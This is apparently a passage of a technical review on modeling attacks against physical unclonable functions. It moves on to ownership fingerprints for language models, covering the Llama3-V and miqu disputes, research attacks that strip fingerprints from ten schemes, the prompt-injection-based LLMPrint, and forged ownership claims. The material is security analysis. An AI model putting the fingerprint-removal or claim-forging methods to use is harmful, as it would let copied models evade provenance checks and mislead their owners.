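Becker describes the earlier barrier as an exponential increase in the number of pairs and credits this finding to the 2010 paper. But Rührmair and colleagues had found the steep increase in computing time, not in pairs. The two descriptions are related, because an attacker has to collect far more pairs to avoid a huge number of restarts.

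Becker's slides cite a later study that kept each attempt's success rate between about a quarter and a half. With 64 stages, the older method used 12,000 pairs for four arbiters, 750,000 for six and 50 million for eight. With 128 stages, it used 400 million for seven arbiters, while the new attack used 300,000 for eight.

Becker concluded that the amount of data the new attack needs grows only linearly with the number of arbiters. The simulations roughly support this up to 16 arbiters, but going from 16 to 32 quadrupled the number of pairs needed. This makes little practical difference, because a 32-arbiter PUF repeats only 63.7 per cent of its responses, close to the 50 per cent expected from coin tosses.

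More reliable circuits make the attack harder, but not enough to stop it. When each of eight simulated arbiters reproduced 99.8 per cent of its responses instead of 98 per cent, the attack needed 2.5 million challenge-response pairs instead of 300,000. A tag as fast as the commercial ones could supply that many in about seven minutes, or 35 minutes if the attacker sent every challenge five times.

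Becker also tried the attack on real responses by XORing the outputs of several commercial tags. Eight tags, each with a 4-way PUF, were equivalent to a 32-way PUF. The attack needed 400,000 pairs and 13 minutes to model the individual 4-way PUFs with about 87.5 per cent accuracy. Nobody had built these combinations as single chips, but the noise came from real silicon. On a single tag, the new method needed more pairs than logistic regression, about 4,000 instead of 1,024.

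Becker concluded from these results that plain XOR PUFs are insecure at any size. That goes beyond his experiments, which tested circuits of 64 and 128 stages but not the 512-stage design that Rührmair and colleagues had thought safe in 2010. But when an attacker can learn the arbiters separately, a longer circuit adds relatively few unknowns to each search. *Breaking XOR Arbiter PUFs with Chosen Challenge Attack* (2023) treats Becker's attack as the end of a period, starting in 2007, when XOR PUFs looked like a promising secure design.

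### Two mistaken assumptions

The usual definition of a strong PUF already allowed an attacker to choose challenges and repeat them, as *Combining Optimization Objectives* (Tobisch, Aghaie and Becker, 2021) points out. Becker's attack therefore needed no new form of access, although designers had assumed that an attacker would learn only from the value of each response bit. Repeating a query to a language model can also reveal more than a single answer does, because the frequency of each answer gives an estimate of its probability.

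Designers had also underestimated how many pairs an attacker could collect. According to Becker, many security analyses used fewer than a million pairs. The commercial tags took 43 milliseconds to produce 256 response bits, so an attacker could collect a million in under three minutes and a billion in about two days. Two days is feasible for someone who has bought or borrowed a tag, though not for a pickpocket.

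Designers could still make either mistake, because they judge resistance from modeling experiments. *Unified Framework for Qualifying Security Boundary of PUFs Against Machine Learning Attacks* observes that these experiments offer no theoretical guarantee.

One defence against Becker's second attack is to stop anyone from repeating a challenge. The tag and the verifier can each contribute part of the challenge, so neither controls all of it. But the verifier then can't rely on stored challenge-response pairs and usually needs a software model of the PUF, which it could use to make a clone.

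A controlled PUF doesn't necessarily solve the problem either, because the data it uses to correct noise before hashing can reveal which responses were unstable. Becker cited an attack that used this information, and left open how to build a strong PUF that could resist the new method.

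## The Interpose PUF and other designs with security proofs

After Becker's attacks, several groups tried to support new strong PUFs with mathematical proofs. The majority-vote XOR PUF (2017) and the Interpose PUF (2019) came with arguments that the attacks known at the time would fail. Later researchers, including some of the Interpose PUF's own designers, found attacks that worked. The lattice PUF (2020) came with a proof that anyone who could efficiently learn its responses could also break a well-studied encryption scheme. Nobody appears to have published a modeling attack that defeats the finished lattice PUF, but the proof covers only attackers who can't choose the challenges.

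### Majority voting in XOR PUFs

*Why Attackers Lose* (Wisiol, Graebnitz and colleagues, 2017) proposed running each arbiter in an XOR PUF many times on the same challenge, so that unstable responses would no longer limit the PUF's size. The chip takes the majority answer from each arbiter and then combines these answers with XOR. If an arbiter gives its usual answer to a difficult challenge 60 per cent of the time and the runs are independent, a majority vote over 51 runs gives that answer about 93 per cent of the time, and a vote over 501 runs gives it practically always.

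The researchers proved that voting can keep such a PUF stable at any size. For almost all challenges, it makes the error rate exponentially small, and the number of votes needed grows only slightly faster than the square of the number of arbiters. They calculated that 24 arbiters would need about 1,400 votes, although their formula gives closer to 1,560. Far fewer were enough in simulations. With 32 arbiters, 51 votes made 80 per cent of challenges at least 95 per cent stable, and about 501 made the whole PUF as stable as a single arbiter.

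This proof is about stability, while the argument for security was based on how the known attacks performed. In simulations, Becker's reliability attack needed exponentially more challenge-response pairs as the number of arbiters grew, and logistic regression was already known to need exponentially many restarts. The researchers concluded that no known attack could model the design in polynomial time, even if the attacker could choose challenges freely. Wisiol and Margraf (2019) repeated the claim in a journal version, *Why attackers lose*.

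The design also has a physical weakness, which Wisiol and colleagues acknowledged. The chip has to store the vote counts briefly, and a count of 260 to 241 reveals a close race in one particular arbiter before the XOR can hide it. *The Interpose PUF* (Nguyen, Sahoo and colleagues, 2019) added that running each arbiter hundreds of times makes the chip slow, and that an attacker can push the temperature or voltage to extremes until the responses become unstable again.

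### Learning from neighbouring challenges

The reliability attack gets no information from a PUF whose responses never change. *Breaking XOR Arbiter PUFs with Chosen Challenge Attack* (Sayadi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025, first posted in 2023) describes another way to tell how close a race was. The attacker sends a random challenge and then 16 slightly different ones, instead of repeating the same challenge. Each variant reverses the sign of one entry of Φ, the list of +1s and −1s that anyone can calculate from the challenge. Reversing one entry usually means changing two adjacent challenge bits.

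In the two-stage example given earlier, w = (2, −2, 1) and Φ = (−1, −1, 1) produced a gap of 1 between the signals. Reversing the sign of Φ₁ changes the gap to 5 and leaves the response unchanged. Reversing the sign of Φ₂ changes it to −3, which flips the response. In a longer circuit with a gap of 10, neither change would flip the response. The share of neighbouring challenges that flip the response therefore indicates how close the original race was.

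A flip in any one arbiter also flips the combined response, so the attacker can search for one arbiter at a time, much as Becker did. On simulated, noise-free PUFs with 64 stages, Sayadi and colleagues modeled the individual arbiters with 95.8 to 98.0 per cent accuracy when there were eight, and 93.6 to 94.8 per cent when there were 16. The attack on 16 arbiters used 500,000 groups of 17 responses, or 8.5 million in all, and each search took about 21 minutes on a laptop.

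Those accuracies apply to single arbiters. If 16 models were each 94 per cent accurate and their errors were independent, combining them would predict the PUF's output only about 56 per cent of the time. A combined attack that also fits the output bits directly provides better evidence. It used 3.4 million responses to predict the output of a noise-free ten-arbiter PUF with 93.0 per cent accuracy. A version that used the same number of ordinary challenge-response pairs, without the information from neighbouring challenges, reached 50.3 per cent, which is no better than guessing.

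This attack never repeats a challenge, so a chip can't stop it by refusing to answer the same one twice. If the chip also refuses the close neighbours of every challenge it has answered, the attacker can reverse two entries of Φ at a time. This still gave models of single arbiters that were 92.8 to 95.2 per cent accurate in a seven-arbiter PUF. Each challenge to a 64-stage PUF has 2,016 neighbours that differ by two entries, so blocking them all would use up the supply of challenges much faster. The researchers describe an effective countermeasure, but it takes up a lot of chip area compared with the PUF itself.

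The 2017 stability theorem is still true, and the security claim was accurate for the attacks known that year. The designers had assumed that an attacker could choose challenges, and the new attack needed no more access than that. It used that access more effectively, in a way they had not considered. The simulations stopped at 16 arbiters, so they don't directly show that a 32-arbiter PUF would fail. However, the attack needed only four times as much data for 16 arbiters as for four, and lost only a little accuracy, so there is little reason to expect that adding more arbiters would make the PUF safe.

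### The Interpose PUF

In August 2019, Nguyen and colleagues proposed the Interpose PUF, which arranges the same arbiters into an upper and a lower XOR PUF. The upper one receives the challenge and produces a single bit, which stays inside the chip. The circuit inserts this bit into the middle of the challenge and sends the lengthened challenge to the lower XOR PUF, which produces the final response. The designers recommended a (1, 10) Interpose PUF, which has one arbiter in the upper part and ten in the lower.

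The hidden bit obstructs both of the main attacks on XOR PUFs. An attacker fitting the lower part by logistic regression doesn't know one bit of its challenge, and that bit affects the response to about half of all challenges. Guessing the bit at random therefore gives at most 75 per cent accuracy, because the guess matters in only half of cases and is right in half of those. The reliability attack has a similar problem, because instability in the upper part reaches the output only about half the time.

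The Interpose PUF's designers claimed to have rigorously proved it secure against all known machine-learning attacks, and so to have solved the open problem of building a practical silicon strong PUF that could withstand them. They argued that reliability attacks could not model the design. Against attacks that use only the response bits, an Interpose PUF with k_up arbiters in its upper part and k_down in its lower part was supposed to be as strong as an XOR PUF with k_down + k_up/2 arbiters. Such attacks were already unable to break a large enough XOR PUF.

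These proofs depended on a list of attack methods. One theorem ranks logistic regression above two other methods for attacking XOR PUFs, and its proof compares how the three search for a solution. Such a theorem can help a designer compare known attacks, but it can't cover a method nobody has thought of yet.

### Splitting the Interpose PUF

*Splitting the Interpose PUF* (Wisiol, Mühl and colleagues, 2020) presented an attack of that kind, which learns the two parts separately. It appeared in December 2019, about four months after the design, and three of its eight authors had helped to create that design.

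The attacker begins by filling in the hidden bit at random, which makes about a quarter of the training examples for the lower part wrong. These errors don't follow any pattern that an XOR PUF could produce, so the model that fits the data best is still the true lower part, or an equivalent version in which the hidden bit has the opposite meaning. Logistic regression can find this model, which is far more accurate than the training data. The designers were therefore wrong to take the 75 per cent ceiling as a sign of resistance.

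With a good model of the lower part, the attacker can work out many of the hidden bits. For each known challenge, the attacker runs the model once with the hidden bit set to 0 and once with it set to 1. If the two predictions differ, the real response shows which value the bit had. If the lower model is 90 per cent accurate, at least 80 per cent of the resulting examples for training the upper part are correct. The attacker can then use the upper model to fill in the hidden bits more accurately and repeat the process.

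In simulations with 64-bit challenges and no noise, the attack's target accuracy was above 95 per cent. The times below allow for failed attempts. They are only roughly comparable because the experiments used different processors and between one and ten parallel threads.

| Arbiters (upper, lower) | Claimed strength, as an XOR PUF | Strength against the attack | Pairs | Expected time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
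| 5, 5 | 7.5 arbiters | 5 arbiters | 1 million | 15 min |
| 6, 6 | 9 arbiters | 6 arbiters | 5 million | 2.5 h |
| 7, 7 | 10.5 arbiters | 7 arbiters | 40 million | 17 h |
| 8, 8 | 12 arbiters | 8 arbiters | 150 million | 11 days |
| 1, 7 | 7.5 arbiters | 7 arbiters | 20 million | 20 h |
| 1, 9 | 9.5 arbiters | 9 arbiters | 750 million | about 8 weeks |

The best earlier attack had reached only four arbiters in each part. The numbers of pairs are large but realistic to collect, since a chip that answers a million challenges a second would produce 750 million pairs in 12.5 minutes.

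Wisiol and colleagues concluded that an Interpose PUF is only about as strong as an XOR PUF with max(k_up, k_down) arbiters. This is a serious loss for designs with equal upper and lower parts, because the upper arbiters add almost nothing. But for the recommended (1, 10) design, the estimate falls only from 10.5 arbiters to 10. That size was still slightly beyond the attack. Versions with 512-bit challenges were well beyond it, but they would need around 25,000 logic gates, too many for a small or cheap RFID tag.

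The equivalence theorem correctly gave the number of arbiters that contribute to a response, but it was a mistake to treat that number as a measure of security. The designers also argued that logistic regression couldn't work on the Interpose PUF, which is true only for attacks that try to learn the whole circuit at once. Likewise, designers who test a model fingerprint against every published attack learn nothing about attacks that combine the known methods differently.

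The researchers also tried five simple modifications of the design. An unadapted general-purpose neural network modeled all five at the sizes tested, and they were easier to model than the original Interpose PUF of comparable size.

### Reliability attacks on the Interpose PUF

After the splitting attack, one of the main claims for the Interpose PUF still held, because Becker's published reliability attack didn't work on it. Wisiol and colleagues suspected that a version tailored to the design might work. In 2021 Tobisch and colleagues, including Becker, confirmed that it did.

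They found that the upper arbiters still had some influence on which responses were unstable, and that an attacker with enough data could detect it. The new attack searches for all the arbiters together, whereas Becker's learned one per run, and it penalises solutions in which two arbiters are alike. It also uses the values of the responses, not just their stability. It broke (1, 10) Interpose PUFs using fewer than 10 million responses, which a chip answering a million challenges a second would supply in under ten seconds. The splitting attack had needed 750 million responses for a smaller design.

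The Interpose PUF resisted Becker's algorithm as published, but its designers were wrong to conclude that reliability attacks in general could not model it. Tobisch and colleagues did confirm that it was harder to break than an ordinary XOR PUF.

Making the responses perfectly stable would remove the information this attack needs, but an attacker could still use information from neighbouring challenges. When Sayadi and colleagues applied their combined attack to noise-free Interpose PUFs, it predicted 93.3 per cent of the responses of a (1, 8) design and 91.3 per cent of those of a (1, 10) design. Three of the four researchers had also helped to design the Interpose PUF.

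### Why an unconditional proof is out of reach

It would be better to prove that no efficient attack exists, known or unknown, but Wisiol and colleagues argue informally that this is unrealistic for most strong PUFs. Anyone who guesses the internal delays of an arbiter-based PUF can quickly check the guess against a set of challenge-response pairs. If P equalled NP, every problem whose solutions are quick to check would also be quick to solve, including finding the delays. A proof that no efficient attack exists would therefore also prove that P and NP are different, which is a major open problem in mathematics.

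Block ciphers and hash functions have the same limitation, and people still rely on them. A designer who wants stronger evidence of security than a list of failed attacks can assume that some well-studied problem is hard and prove that breaking the PUF would require solving it. If the assumption holds, the proof rules out every efficient attack of the specified kind, including ones nobody has invented yet.

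### The lattice PUF

In *Lattice PUF*, Wang, Xi and Orshansky (2020) criticised the Interpose PUF's proof for relying on recent conjectures drawn from experiments. They built a strong PUF whose security relies instead on the difficulty of the learning-with-errors problem, which is also the basis of several encryption schemes that cryptographers expect to withstand quantum computers.

In this problem, an attacker tries to find a secret list of numbers, s. The attacker sees many public lists a, each with a number b that equals a·s plus a small random error. All the arithmetic is modulo a fixed number q, so it wraps around like the hours on a clock. Nobody knows an efficient way to find s, although the attacker could do it by solving linear equations if there were no errors.

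An encryption scheme can hide one bit in b by adding q/2 if the bit is 1 and nothing if it is 0. Someone who knows s subtracts a·s and checks whether the result is closer to 0 or to q/2. The lattice PUF uses q = 256. Suppose a·s is 200, the error is 5 and the bit is 1. Then b is 200 + 5 + 128 = 333, which wraps round to 77. The chip calculates 77 − 200 = −123, which wraps round to 133. This is closer to 128 than to 0, so the chip outputs 1.

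In the lattice PUF, the challenge is an encrypted bit and the response is the decrypted bit. The secret key s consists of 160 eight-bit numbers and comes from a weak PUF, the power-up pattern of a memory array. The manufacturing differences therefore supply only the key, and ordinary digital logic performs the decryption.

The proof works by contradiction. Suppose a program could learn to predict the chip's responses from challenge-response pairs. Anyone can produce as many of these pairs as they like by encrypting bits they choose with the encryption scheme's public key. They could train the program on these pairs without seeing the chip, then use it to decrypt other people's messages. If the encryption is secure, no such program can exist, whether it uses logistic regression, a neural network or something new.

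The assumption that learning with errors is hard has unusually good support. Cryptographers have proved that solving typical instances of it would also solve the hardest instances of certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. A proof that only some instances are hard would be of little use, because a chip's key could still give a typical instance that is easy.

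### Limits of the lattice PUF's proof

The proof assumes a passive attacker, who sees challenges and responses but can't choose the challenges. Wang and colleagues themselves described how an active attacker could break the basic design. The attacker keeps the list a fixed and tries all 256 values of b. The point at which the response changes from 0 to 1 reveals a·s exactly. Repeating this for about 160 different lists gives enough equations to solve for the key. This takes about 41,000 responses, which the chip could produce in roughly two seconds.

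To prevent this, the designers added a counter that goes up by one with every response and changes *a* each time, so the attacker can't keep *a* fixed. This stops the attack they described, but the theorem about passive attackers doesn't show that every other choice of challenges is harmless. That gap is important for a strong PUF because the usual definition lets the attacker choose the challenges. *A Provably Secure Strong PUF based on LWE* (Xi, Li and colleagues, 2023) still based the design's security on the same hardness assumption.

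The finished chip also differs from the scheme in the theorem. The basic design needs 1,288 challenge bits for every response bit, or 128,800 for a 100-bit response. To reduce this to 1,056 bits, the server sends a short seed, which a simple circuit on the chip expands into the lists of numbers. Wang and colleagues justify this circuit by its resistance to the standard attacks on learning with errors, which is again an argument from known attacks. The formula for b in the shortened challenge also includes the chip's key, s, so a server that makes its own challenges has to know the key and could imitate the chip.

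The designers estimate that a successful attack would take 2¹²⁸ operations. This estimate is also based on the best known attacks, because the theorem doesn't determine how large the key must be. It is still much more trustworthy than the estimates for arbiter circuits, because cryptographers have studied lattice problems since the 1980s. Wang and colleagues also tried machine-learning attacks on their design. After training on a million pairs, their neural networks still got between 49.76 and 49.87 per cent of responses wrong, while a network of the same type got less than 2 per cent wrong on an XOR PUF with four arbiters.

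A PUF based on a hard problem can also be insecure if its designers use the problem carelessly. Some earlier designs relied on learning with errors or a closely related problem but reused the same secret errors for many challenges, which makes the problem easy to solve, so their designers had to hide the raw responses behind a hash function. Wang and colleagues estimate that one such design takes up 9,825 slices, the small blocks of logic that make up an FPGA.

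The lattice PUF needs 45 slices for its main logic, compared with about 80 for a PUF built around AES, the standard cipher, a saving its designers call minor. An error in a single bit of the key would change the chip's behaviour completely, so the lattice PUF needs another 233 slices for error correction and about 6,500 memory cells to produce a reliable 1,280-bit key. It takes about 4.4 milliseconds to produce a 100-bit response. Both the lattice and AES designs depend on keeping a key secret inside the chip, which strong PUFs were originally meant to avoid.

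An attacker may be able to get that key by measuring the chip instead of modeling it. *Binary Ring-LWE Hardware with Power Side-Channel Countermeasures* reports that a straightforward circuit for a related encryption scheme leaked secrets through its power consumption, even to the simplest kind of analysis. With countermeasures, a more advanced attack needed 40 times as many measurements. A lattice PUF is a different circuit, but it does similar arithmetic with a secret key, and its security proof covers only what an attacker can learn from challenges and responses.

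### Security assessment in 2025 and 2026

Designers still judge a new PUF mainly by modeling experiments, and each major break has given them another attack to try. After splitting the Interpose PUF, Wisiol and colleagues recommended including a neural-network attack in every security analysis. In the 2025 version of their paper, Sayadi and colleagues suggested that their combined attack could become a new standard test for arbiter-based designs.

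*Unified Framework for Qualifying Security Boundary of PUFs Against Machine Learning Attacks*, from January 2026, criticises this approach. An attack usually has to suit a particular circuit, so a new design can look secure only because nobody has adapted an attack to it yet. The Heterogeneous Feed-Forward PUF, for example, appeared in 2020 and was not broken until 2024. Researchers who build authentication protocols on PUFs typically assume that modeling attacks will fail.

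The paper proposes a way to estimate, independently of any learning algorithm, how well the responses an attacker has seen predict the response to a new challenge. The calculation covers all possible PUFs of a given design that would have produced the responses seen so far. If nearly all of them would give the same response to the new challenge, the attacker can in principle predict it. If they are evenly divided, no algorithm can do better than guess. Exact formulas become impractical as the number of challenge-response pairs grows, so the calculation uses random sampling.

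This calculation allows a fair comparison between different circuits, provided the mathematical model of each circuit is accurate. However, it measures only how much information the challenge-response pairs contain, not how long it would take to use that information. A fairly small number of pairs is enough, in principle, to determine a lattice PUF's key, so the PUF would count as predictable even though finding the key would take an impractical amount of computing.

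## Ownership fingerprints tested against a hostile host

An ownership fingerprint lets a developer show that another model is a copy or modified version of its own. Nasery and colleagues cite two disputes from 2024, over Llama3-V and miqu-1-70b, to explain why developers want one. In both, people noticed suspicious similarities and somebody then admitted the truth, so the evidence never had to withstand a determined opponent. In 2025, Nasery and colleagues attacked ten published fingerprinting schemes and defeated most of them.

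### Llama3-V and miqu-1-70b

Two Stanford undergraduates and a third developer promoted Llama3-V, a model for interpreting images and text. pzc163, a user of the model-sharing site Hugging Face, accused the team of copying MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, a model from the Chinese group OpenBMB. In a discussion on the site, pzc163 pointed out that the two models had the same structure and the same configuration file, apart from renamed variables. The models also split text into tokens the same way, including special tokens that OpenBMB had defined.

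OpenBMB then investigated and replied in the same discussion. Its best evidence from the models' outputs came from an ability it had never announced. It had trained its model to read ancient Chinese characters written on bamboo between 475 and 221 BC, using newly scanned, unpublished images. On about 1,000 of these images, Llama3-V gave the same answer as OpenBMB's model 87 per cent of the time, while no other pair of models in the comparison agreed on any. OpenBMB's model made 194 mistakes and Llama3-V made 236, and 182 of these coincided. If the mistakes had been independent, only about 46 would have coincided. Difficult characters would make any two models' mistakes coincide more often, but they wouldn't explain how Llama3-V had learned to read the script.

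The dispute ended on 3 June 2024, when Siddharth Sharma and Aksh Garg, the two undergraduates, admitted failing to credit the Chinese researchers, according to Times Higher Education's *Chinese media turns Stanford AI plagiarism into 'propaganda'* (2024). TechNode's *Stanford AI project authors apologize for plagiarizing Chinese large language model* (2024) reports that they apologised for not verifying the model's originality, said their colleague Mustafa had written the code, and announced that they would withdraw the model.

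There had been some concealment. Somebody had renamed the variables, and pzc163 reported that the team deleted a post raising the accusation. OpenBMB also found, with a question mark, that Llama3-V behaved somewhat like OpenBMB's own model with random noise added, but nobody showed that the noise was a disguise. Outsiders had no reason to hide or fake the bamboo ability because they didn't know about it. Nasery and colleagues credit the model's withdrawal to black-box fingerprinting, but the accusers also had Llama3-V's code and weights, which a company selling only API access would have kept private.

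The second dispute began around 28 January 2024, when an anonymous user posted a model called miqu-1-70b on Hugging Face. VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model* reports that it used the same prompt format as models from the French developer Mistral. People guessed that the name stood for "Mistral quantized", meaning that the model's weights had been rounded to save memory. The model's outputs gave little evidence of who had made it. Users shared benchmark results, which came close to those of OpenAI's GPT-4 on one test, but a high score doesn't identify a developer.

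Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked a "quantised (and watermarked) version of an old model". The guesses based on the name and the prompt format were therefore right about the developer. Dataconomy (2024) called the model a leak of Mistral Medium, but Mensch didn't name that model in his statement.

Mensch did not say whether the watermark had helped to trace the leak. In *Might consider attribution*, a discussion on the leaked model's page, one user asked whether quantization had avoided the watermark, and another replied that Mistral had given the quantized version to its partners. Nobody there offered evidence that anyone had tried to remove the watermark, and the model's name and prompt format did little to hide its origin.

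### Secret questions and answers

Most ownership fingerprints use secret question-and-answer pairs prepared in advance instead of such lucky discoveries. To train a pair into a model, the owner picks a question that customers are unlikely to ask and fine-tunes the model (trains it further) until it reliably gives a chosen answer. One scheme, EditMF, inserts invented facts instead, so that the model can name the hero of a novel that doesn't exist. *Hey, That's My Model! Introducing Chain & Hash, An LLM Fingerprinting Technique* (Russinovich, Cai and Salem, 2024) trains the model until it gives each chosen answer with a probability of at least 90 per cent, and mixes in other questions with the model's original answers to keep the rest of its behaviour the same.

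ProFLingo is one of the schemes that discover pairs instead. It searches for a string of characters to put before a common-knowledge question so that one particular model answers wrongly, for example by saying that the Sun rises in the north. This works even for a model that is already public.

Both methods depend on secrecy. A host who doesn't know the questions can't simply train the model to answer them differently, so designers worried mainly about accidental damage. Fine-tuning the model for a new task, quantizing it or merging it with another model might overwrite the pairs. Designers tested fingerprints against these changes and called them robust if they survived. Nasery and colleagues criticise this definition as too narrow, because it covers only changes made by people who aren't trying to remove the fingerprint.

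Russinovich and colleagues tested their fingerprints more thoroughly than most. After fine-tuning one fingerprinted model on medical conversations, they needed at most 25 queries for a 99 per cent chance of seeing two of the ten secret answers, which is enough to claim ownership under their rules. They also tried standing instructions like those a company might give its chatbot. When they told a model carrying the older Instructional Fingerprinting scheme to answer courteously, the probability of its secret reply fell below 4 per cent. Their own scheme trains the model to ignore such instructions when it is asked a secret question. In their hardest test, another model reworded every answer, and only two of the ten secret answers survived, just enough for a claim. They note that a host with such a capable rewording model might as well use that instead of the stolen one.

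### The attacks on ten schemes

Nasery and colleagues assumed that the host, who holds the weights but not the secret pairs, has no other model of equal quality. They put fingerprints into Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models with about one billion or eight billion parameters. Their success rate is the share of fingerprint questions for which the verifier no longer found a match:

| Scheme | Source of the fingerprint | Weaknesses | Success rate |
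|---|---|---|---|
| Instructional Fingerprinting | Trained in | Exact matching, overconfident answers, unnatural questions, leaking statistics | 100% |
| Perinucleus | Trained in | Exact matching, overconfident answers, leaking statistics | 100% |
| Chain & Hash | Trained in | Exact matching, overconfident answers | 100% |
| ImF | Trained in | Exact matching, overconfident answers | 100% |
| MergePrint | Discovered, then trained in | Exact matching, overconfident answers, unnatural questions | 100% |
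| FPEdit | Edited into the weights | Exact matching | 100% |
| RoFL | Discovered | Unnatural questions | 100% |
| ProFLingo | Discovered | Unnatural questions | 100% |
| EditMF | Edited into the weights | Exact matching | 94% |
| Domain-specific watermark | Trained in | Leaking statistics | 65% |

With exact matching, the verifier looks for particular words and doesn't count an answer that says the same thing in different words. Overconfident answers are a side effect of memorisation. The model gives the secret answer a far higher probability than it gives to ordinary answers, and a host with the weights can see this. Unnatural questions contain strings that no customer would type. Statistics leak when a pattern meant for a few secret questions also appears in everyday answers. For example, the domain-specific watermark was supposed to appear mainly in answers about health, but Nasery and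 colleagues detected it in about a third of texts on other subjects.

Nasery and colleagues overstate their results for EditMF and the watermark when they write in their abstract that the attacks bypass authentication "completely" for all ten schemes. Some of the 100 per cent figures also depend on a strict matching rule. When the verifier accepted the secret answer anywhere in the reply, the attack success rate was 95 per cent against Chain & Hash and about 90 per cent against FPEdit, where the attack also reduced the model's benchmark performance by nearly 10 per cent. When the verifier asked each EditMF question in four different wordings, the success rate fell to about 70 per cent on a Llama model but stayed close to 95 per cent on a Qwen model.

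A success rate of 65 per cent means that 65 of every 100 questions, taken individually, fail to reveal the watermark, not that the host escapes detection 65 per cent of the time. The other 35 still showed the watermark at a level that unmarked text should reach about once in 100 questions, so an owner who combined the answers would have strong evidence. Nasery and colleagues accept that more queries would help the owner, but warn that the extra queries might reveal the watermark's subject to the host, who could then refuse such questions. Similarly, the 95 per cent result for Chain & Hash came from a model with 128 secret pairs, so about six answers would still have matched. Whether six is enough depends on how often unrelated models produce those words by chance, which happens more often under a lenient matching rule.

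But if every question fails, the owner has nothing left to combine. For most schemes, the host made every question fail, or nearly every one, while the model lost less than 10 per cent of its benchmark performance. The experiments covered chatbots but not models that use tools or reason at length before answering.

All ten results concern removing fingerprints. They show that a copy can pass as an unrelated model, so when the host has a reason to cheat, failing to find a fingerprint is weak evidence that the model isn't a copy. They don't show that a test can falsely match an unrelated model.

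### LLMPrint and what the host knows

Nasery and colleagues recommended natural-looking questions, answers that don't stand out in the model's probabilities, fingerprints independent of one another, and a test that doesn't rely on exact memorisation. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) proposed LLMPrint, a method that follows some of these recommendations. Hu and colleagues presented it in July 2026 at ACL, a conference on language processing.

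LLMPrint fingerprints a model without changing it. The owner searches for 300 prompts, each of which makes the model slightly prefer one word to another from the same category, such as "cat" to "dog". Each preference supplies one bit, and the verifier compares the suspect's 300 bits with the original model's, much as a server compares the responses of a PUF. If the API returns logprobs, the verifier can read each preference directly. Otherwise it has to send every prompt 100 times and count the words, which takes 30,000 queries.

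Two unrelated PUFs disagree on about half their bits, but two unrelated language models may not. In one experiment, models derived from the original disagreed with it on 40 per cent of the bits on average, and unrelated models on 86 per cent. Hu and colleagues therefore set the match threshold by testing 13 unrelated models. At the threshold they chose, about 5 per cent of unrelated models should be wrongly identified as matches if the scores follow a normal distribution.

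LLMPrint was tested on five original models and 693 variants published by people outside the study (463 further trained and 230 quantized). Using only text outputs, it recognised between 81 and 98 per cent of the variants derived from each original model, and wrongly matched at most 1.5 per cent of the others. TRAP, an older method for discovering pairs, wrongly matched at least half of the unrelated models when the original was Llama 3, so a match from it would have been poor evidence even without an attacker.

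Hu and colleagues attribute LLMPrint's misses mainly to variants that further processing had badly damaged. That explanation fits the Mistral variants LLMPrint missed, which had lost about 20 percentage points on at least one benchmark. But the missed variants of a small DeepSeek model had lost only five or six points, so an owner could still fail to recognise a usable copy.

The results against a hostile host depend on what that host knows. Hu and colleagues tested three cases, all with Llama 3 and starting from variants that LLMPrint had correctly recognised:

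- A host who had the exact prompts and word pairs escaped every time.
- A host who knew the method, its settings and the instruction that begins every prompt, but not the word pairs, reduced detection to 16.7 per cent.
- A host who knew only the general method, and had to guess the settings and the instruction, left detection at 96.7 per cent.

Hu and colleagues conclude that LLMPrint is strongly robust, and consider the second host better informed than a real one would be. But that host is the closest to Nasery and colleagues' host, who can reproduce the whole procedure except its random choices. Hu and colleagues have also published their code, settings and opening instruction. An owner could choose a different instruction and keep it secret, but the 96.7 per cent figure would then depend on keeping both that short sentence and the word pairs secret.

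LLMPrint avoids some of the weaknesses that defeated the earlier schemes, because it needs no memorised answer and its preferences are deliberately slight. Its prompts still look odd, but about 81 per cent of them passed a filter for unnatural text, and those were enough to recognise 92 per cent of the further-trained Llama variants. These tests all measure whether the fingerprint can be removed. Hu and colleagues didn't test whether someone could imitate it by building an unrelated model that matched the 300 bits. Such imitation matters more than removal when a customer is checking which model an API serves.

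### False claims and prior commitment

False claims are closer to forgery than to removal, because they produce a match with a model that isn't a copy. In Liu and colleagues' experiments on image classifiers, the accuser slightly altered pictures so that many independently trained models gave the same kind of wrong answer, then presented those answers as the fingerprint of a stolen model.

Amazon's image-recognition service gave the telltale answer for about 68 per cent of the accuser's 100 pictures. For the five schemes that counted such answers, the judge's compromise thresholds ranged from 3 to 56 per cent, so every claim succeeded. In another experiment, an accuser whose model was only 75 per cent accurate could claim ownership of one that was 86 per cent accurate. *FIT-Print* (2025) reports a similar failure in three methods that measure how alike two models are. After the attack, independent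 models looked about as close to the accuser's model as real copies did, or closer.

Liu and colleagues required timestamped commitments, but the commitments didn't prevent these false claims, because an accuser can commit in advance to questions that will match almost any model. Without timestamps, the accuser can fit the questions to one innocent model, and such claims are harder to expose because the questions don't match other models. In 2023, Liu and colleagues knew of no model with a timestamp.

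Chain & Hash, a scheme by Russinovich and colleagues, prevents an accuser from choosing which answer goes with each question. The owner writes ten questions and a list of 256 possible answers, such as "Absolutely" or "Without a doubt". A cryptographic hash function turns each question, together with the complete lists of questions and answers, into a random-looking number whose last byte selects the answer. Anyone can repeat the calculation. Changing one word in one question reassigns the answers to all ten, so an accuser can't simply record an unrelated model's answers and call them a fingerprint.

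Russinovich and colleagues calculate that the chance of guessing all the assigned answers is at most 1 in 256 for each question, or about 1 in 10²⁴ for ten. But a claim needs only two matches out of ten. They measured that an unrelated model gives any one assigned answer less than once in 1,000 tries, which puts the chance of an accidental match at about 1 in 22,000. That is still small, but it holds only if the owner fixed the questions before seeing the suspect's answers, and the hash doesn't prove when the owner fixed them.

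Russinovich and colleagues settle competing claims by looking for the earliest public version of the model that carries a claimant's fingerprint. This wouldn't have worked for a model like miqu, which Mistral had shared only with customers. A deposited commitment like the one Liu and colleagues require would solve this problem, because it dates the claim without making the model public.

The hash also has to cover every detail of the question. DAWN, one of the image schemes that Liu and colleagues defeated, used a secret key and a hash to assign its answers, but it hashed a simplified version of each picture. The accuser's small alterations therefore usually changed the models' answers without changing the assigned answer. Chain & Hash closes this gap by hashing the exact text of the questions. Russinovich and colleagues argue from the hash's properties that the scheme resists false claims,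 but they don't test it against a dishonest accuser.

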